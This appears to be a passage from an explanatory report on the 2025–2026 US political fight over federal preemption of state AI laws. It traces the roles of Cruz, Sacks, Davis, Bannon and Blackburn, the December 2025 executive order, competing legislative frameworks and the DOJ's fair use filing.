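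Thierer relied on Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce. A company offers the same AI model in every state, so a California rule on the model can affect users who have no vote in California.

Congress can almost certainly override state AI laws if it sets rules of its own. Preemption's supporters need it to act because courts are unlikely to strike down those laws otherwise. The Supreme Court does strike down some state laws that burden interstate commerce, under a principle called the dormant commerce clause. But in 2023 it upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A California AI law could survive for the same reason. The Harvard Law Review adds that a president can't act in Congress's place by attaching new conditions to federal grants, because only Congress can authorise such conditions.

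Some of the moratorium's critics still want Congress to take charge. Mackenzie Arnold, one of the two lawyers who had found flaws in Cruz's drafts, later co-wrote *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026), which argues that Congress, not the states, must control a technology central to national security.

Davis's position is closer to that of Cruz and the tech right than to Greene's. He has said he would accept preemption if a federal law protected the four Cs (children, creators, conservatives and communities), so he is defending state power mainly because Congress has offered nothing to replace it. A strong federal law could satisfy Davis and still offend Republicans who think the states should decide.

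### How far "libertarian" fits

Some supporters of preemption are real libertarians. Thierer's original proposal would have restrained federal regulators as well as the states. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, hoped in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a presidential veto would keep federal AI legislation light. Club for Growth supported Cruz because it thought California and Colorado might "regulate AI to death", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*.

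The label fits Cruz less well. He helped pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. He also says he prefers targeted rules to no rules.

The label "libertarian" suits Sacks and Andreessen least. Sacks asked for "a single federal or national framework", and Andreessen called federal AI legislation "essential". In 2023 Sacks also campaigned for the government to rescue Silicon Valley Bank. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were complaining that his improvised restrictions on AI were worse than anything Biden had proposed. They wanted predictable national rules, as businesses often do, and a libertarian might well object to the rules they would accept.

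### Charges of self-interest

Michigan Public reports that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI while he advised Trump. He needed ethics waivers to work on policy that could affect their value. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers". Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. He had sold his stakes in Amazon, Meta and Musk's company xAI. The investments give him a financial interest in light regulation, but they don't show that he holds his views because of it. Even Bannon said he worried more about Sacks's judgement than about his conflicts of interest.

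Critics have also questioned Andreessen's claim to speak for start-ups, which he calls "Little Tech". Masnick points out in *ai policy* that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. Conflicting state laws could still harm start-ups.

Sacks has made accusations of his own, though not against Davis. Fortune (2025) reports that he attributed public distrust of AI to a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he suggested someone had "orchestrated" a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Davis dismissed opponents of Blackburn's bill as "Big Tech-funded front groups", but his statement did not name them or give evidence of their funding.

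Davis campaigns against monopolists but has corporate clients of his own. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that they included Walmart, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the property company Compass, and that he earned as much as $300,000 a month protecting companies from antitrust enforcement. There is no evidence that any of these clients paid him to take a position on state AI laws.

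Cruz and Andreessen do not appear to have replied to Davis by name. They answered the arguments and not the man.

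## How Davis moved from blocking preemption to bargaining over its terms

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, four months after the Senate vote. Cruz and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise sought to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, according to an Axios report cited in *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium* (Adams, 2025). Congress treats the NDAA as a bill it must pass, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. But unlike the budget bill, the NDAA could not pass with Republican votes alone. Nguyen explains in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that Democrats and Republicans on the Armed Services Committees had to agree on the wording.

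On 19 November, during those talks, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked from the White House. The draft involved Sacks in most of the agency work it called for, according to Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025). The White House reportedly held the order back while Congress debated the NDAA, but the leak probably hurt the talks anyway. Nguyen writes that the draft stunned even advocates of preemption, and that people in Washington saw it as an attempt to concentrate power over AI policy in Sacks's hands.

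By 3 December it was clear that Congress would leave preemption out of the NDAA. The next day Fox News published an article in which Davis named Cruz as the leader of the push for preemption. The article appeared too late to have caused the defeat, but Axios had listed Davis among the Republican opponents of preemption two weeks earlier. He later said that his group and Bannon's policy team had helped stop both the budget provision and the NDAA attempt. His part in the NDAA defeat is harder to judge because negotiators settled the bill's wording in private.

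Inside Telecom, a trade news site, reports that several people involved in the talks said the White House had refused, largely because of Sacks, to accept federal rules on child safety and advanced AI models in exchange for preemption. The site is a weak source for a claim about private talks. If the claim is right, negotiators were already discussing the kind of trade that Davis soon demanded in public.

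### The four Cs

After the NDAA attempt failed, Davis took his demand for the four Cs (children, creators, conservatives and communities) to Bannon's podcast. "If the four Cs aren't addressed," he said, according to South Shore Press, "there is no path to federal preemption. We'll stop it again." He added that negotiations with Trump's AI team, including Sacks, were under way and that draft bills were circulating.

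Davis warned that without federal standards, AI could show children explicit content, weaken creators' ownership of their work and allow political censorship. He was less specific about communities, a word Blackburn later took to mean households and towns that might have to pay for the energy and water that data centres use.

Bannon and other conservatives used the same list in a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. They objected to the argument that AI companies need fair use to compete with China, according to a New York Post report quoted by the blogger Currier.

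Davis also said technology companies now conceded that any federal framework had to address the four Cs. The best evidence for this is the executive order Trump signed on 11 December, which differed from the leaked draft on exactly these subjects.

### From the leaked draft to the signed order

An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Federal agencies have to act on it, as Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* points out, and they need some existing legal authority to do so. The leaked and signed versions relied on much the same measures:

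- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law burdened interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or was unlawful for some other reason.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of state laws that conflicted with Trump's policy. States on the list would lose access to leftover BEAD broadband money that was not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
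- Other agencies would consider withholding discretionary grants from states with such laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when a state law requiring changes to an AI model's truthful output would force a company to deceive its customers. Federal law against deception would then override the state law.

The funding threats were legally doubtful. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, compares them with two Supreme Court cases. In 1987 the court let Congress withhold five percent of highway money from states that allowed drinking before 21, partly because the condition was related to road safety. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten all of a state's Medicaid money to make the state expand the programme. Rules on chatbots or hiring software have no obvious connection with laying broadband cable. Both versions of the order tried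 to establish a connection by requiring the Commerce Department to describe how differing state AI laws threatened the broadband programme.

The leaked draft, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, attacked a California law on catastrophic AI risks and accused the people behind such laws of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Trump dropped both passages from the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The only state he named in it was Colorado, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted.

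He also changed the section on legislation. In the draft, Sacks and the White House's legislative affairs director were to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws, with no exemptions. In the signed order, Sacks shared the task with Kratsios, and the two could not propose overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The White House could exempt other topics later.

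Under a new sentence with no equivalent in the leaked draft, the federal framework should ensure that "children are protected, censorship is prevented, copyrights are respected, and communities are safeguarded". This is Davis's list, with censorship standing for conservatives and copyrights for creators. Davis had described talks with Sacks's team, so his influence is a reasonable explanation, though it is unclear who wrote the sentence. Other populists pitched two alternative orders to the White House that week, one of them built around "human flourishing", but Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reports that the attempt failed.

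The carve-outs applied only to the recommendation to Congress. If a state required chatbot companies to check users' ages, Sacks and Kratsios, the president's advisers, could not propose that Congress override the law, but the Commerce Department could still put it on the list and the task force could still sue. State laws protecting creators had no carve-out, so Sacks and Kratsios could still propose overriding Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had tried to save in July.

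### Davis praises the order and Bannon attacks it

Davis called the order a "big win". Sacks, whom he had spent months opposing, acknowledged "our differences on tech policy" but welcomed Davis's view.

Bannon disagreed with Davis, his ally, about the order. He told Axios by text that Sacks had "face-planted twice" in trying to put "AI Amnesty" into must-pass bills and now "completely misleads the President on preemption". Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also criticised the order, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*. The populist right had largely united against Cruz's moratorium, but two of its leading voices now gave opposite accounts of the order.

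Davis had some reason to be pleased. Three weeks earlier the White House had been ready to seek preemption without any protections, and now the president had signed a statement that a federal law needed them. But the order's threats against the states took effect immediately, while the protections depended on a law that Congress had not written.

The administration's conduct over the next few months supported Bannon's suspicion. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a state bill that would have made AI developers publish safety and child protection plans, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. It did so even though the order had a carve-out for child safety. In March, more than 50 Republican state legislators wrote to Trump to object to this kind of interference.

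### The White House framework and Blackburn's bill

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a three-page framework of recommendations to Congress. Cruz and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported it. The framework proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test AI products under relaxed rules, and Cruz already had a bill on that subject.

Blackburn released a much longer draft bill the same month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In July 2025 she had argued that Congress should not block state laws before passing protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The draft combined that act with preemption. She also adopted the four Cs, which Lennett credits Davis with coining, and named Davis among her supporters in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026).

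Davis said that the bill delivered "exactly what President Trump directed" and that Blackburn had worked "in coordination with" Sacks. Blackburn said that it would achieve the framework's six main objectives. But the bill and the framework differ on each of the four Cs, as their texts and *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (Kraus, 2026) show.

| | White House framework | Blackburn's draft bill |
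|---|---|---|
| Children | Age checks, parental controls and features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation | A ban on companion chatbots for minors, and the Kids Online Safety Act |
| Creators | Courts decide whether AI training is lawful; protection against unauthorised digital replicas | A right to sue over training without consent; protection against unauthorised digital replicas |
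| Conservatives | A ban on federal officials pressuring companies to alter content for partisan reasons | Outside audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias |
| Communities | Protection for household electricity bills; states keep zoning powers over data centres | Data centre operators pay all the energy and water infrastructure costs of their sites |

The White House said it believed that training AI on copyrighted works was legal, but it acknowledged that others disagreed and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. It also suggested that Congress consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, but said the law should not address when a company needed a licence. An author whose book a company had used would therefore still have to defeat the company's fair use defence. Blackburn's bill would instead let the author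 bring a new federal claim that depended on whether the company had obtained explicit consent.

The White House and Blackburn also disagreed over developer liability. The White House wanted to stop states from penalising developers when somebody else used their models unlawfully, and it warned Congress against "open-ended liability" over content shown to children. Blackburn wanted chatbot developers to have a duty to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm to users, and her draft would also end websites' protection under Section 230. Both included preemption, but AI companies would face more lawsuits under her bill than under the White House framework.

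The censorship provisions also reflect Cruz's and Davis's different fears. The White House proposed to restrain government officials, as Cruz would want, while Blackburn proposed to check the companies' own systems for bias, which is closer to Davis's complaint.

The White House framework brought back the child safety wording that had caused trouble in July 2025, saying that states should be able to enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. Kraus considers a narrow reading of that term possible, and under it a law written for chatbots might again lose its protection. That would be hard to reconcile with the December order's carve-out for child safety. Blackburn's draft avoided the problem by keeping any state law that protected minors more strongly than her bill did.

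Davis supported a bill that met most of his demands and called it the president's policy, although the White House had put a different policy in writing and Cruz had endorsed that one.

### The OpenAI filing

Sacks had left his White House post by May 2026, when The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* called him Trump's former AI czar. But he still had influence, and the same report says Trump dropped a planned executive order on AI after Sacks passed on the industry's concerns. By then, Bannon was asking for more than the four Cs. He and more than 60 other Trump allies urged the president to have the most powerful AI models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

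The copyright dispute returned on 1 September, when the Justice Department filed a statement in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The department argued that training AI models on copyrighted works should count as fair use because it is new and transformative, but said the same argument might not cover the models' output. Such statements do not bind a court, but Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *Scoop*, note that they can carry considerable weight. Their sources said that the filing had surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path* reports that it also departed from the department's long record of siding with copyright owners.

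Davis demanded that the department withdraw the filing. He had praised an order that promised respect for copyrights, and nine months later the same administration was asking a judge to rule for an AI company on the copyright question he cared about most. The department could reply that fair use is part of copyright law. The White House had already given its opinion of AI training in March, when it also asked Congress to let the courts decide. Now the administration was trying to influence a court's decision. A win for OpenAI would also weaken Davis's bargaining position, because AI companies would have less reason to accept a consent rule in return for preemption.

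### Preemption in December 2026

Meanwhile, a bipartisan group in the House had proposed a narrower bargain. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had argued for a moratorium in 2025, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people and companies use the models. In return, large developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements.

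Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". Davis's position on the draft is unclear.

The draft bill would have mixed results for Davis's four Cs. A state law that kept children away from companion chatbots would probably survive, because it governs how companies offer a model to the public. Creators would lose some protection. Trahan's office said the bill would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, which can help authors find out whether a company has used their books. The draft focused on model safety and the workforce, and its main provisions did not include Blackburn's proposed right to sue over training.

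By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. A court had blocked Colorado's law, but states could still pass and enforce others. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

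The November elections changed who would negotiate the next attempt at preemption. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship and with it his control over which AI bills the committee considers. Democrats will still need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster on most bills, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.
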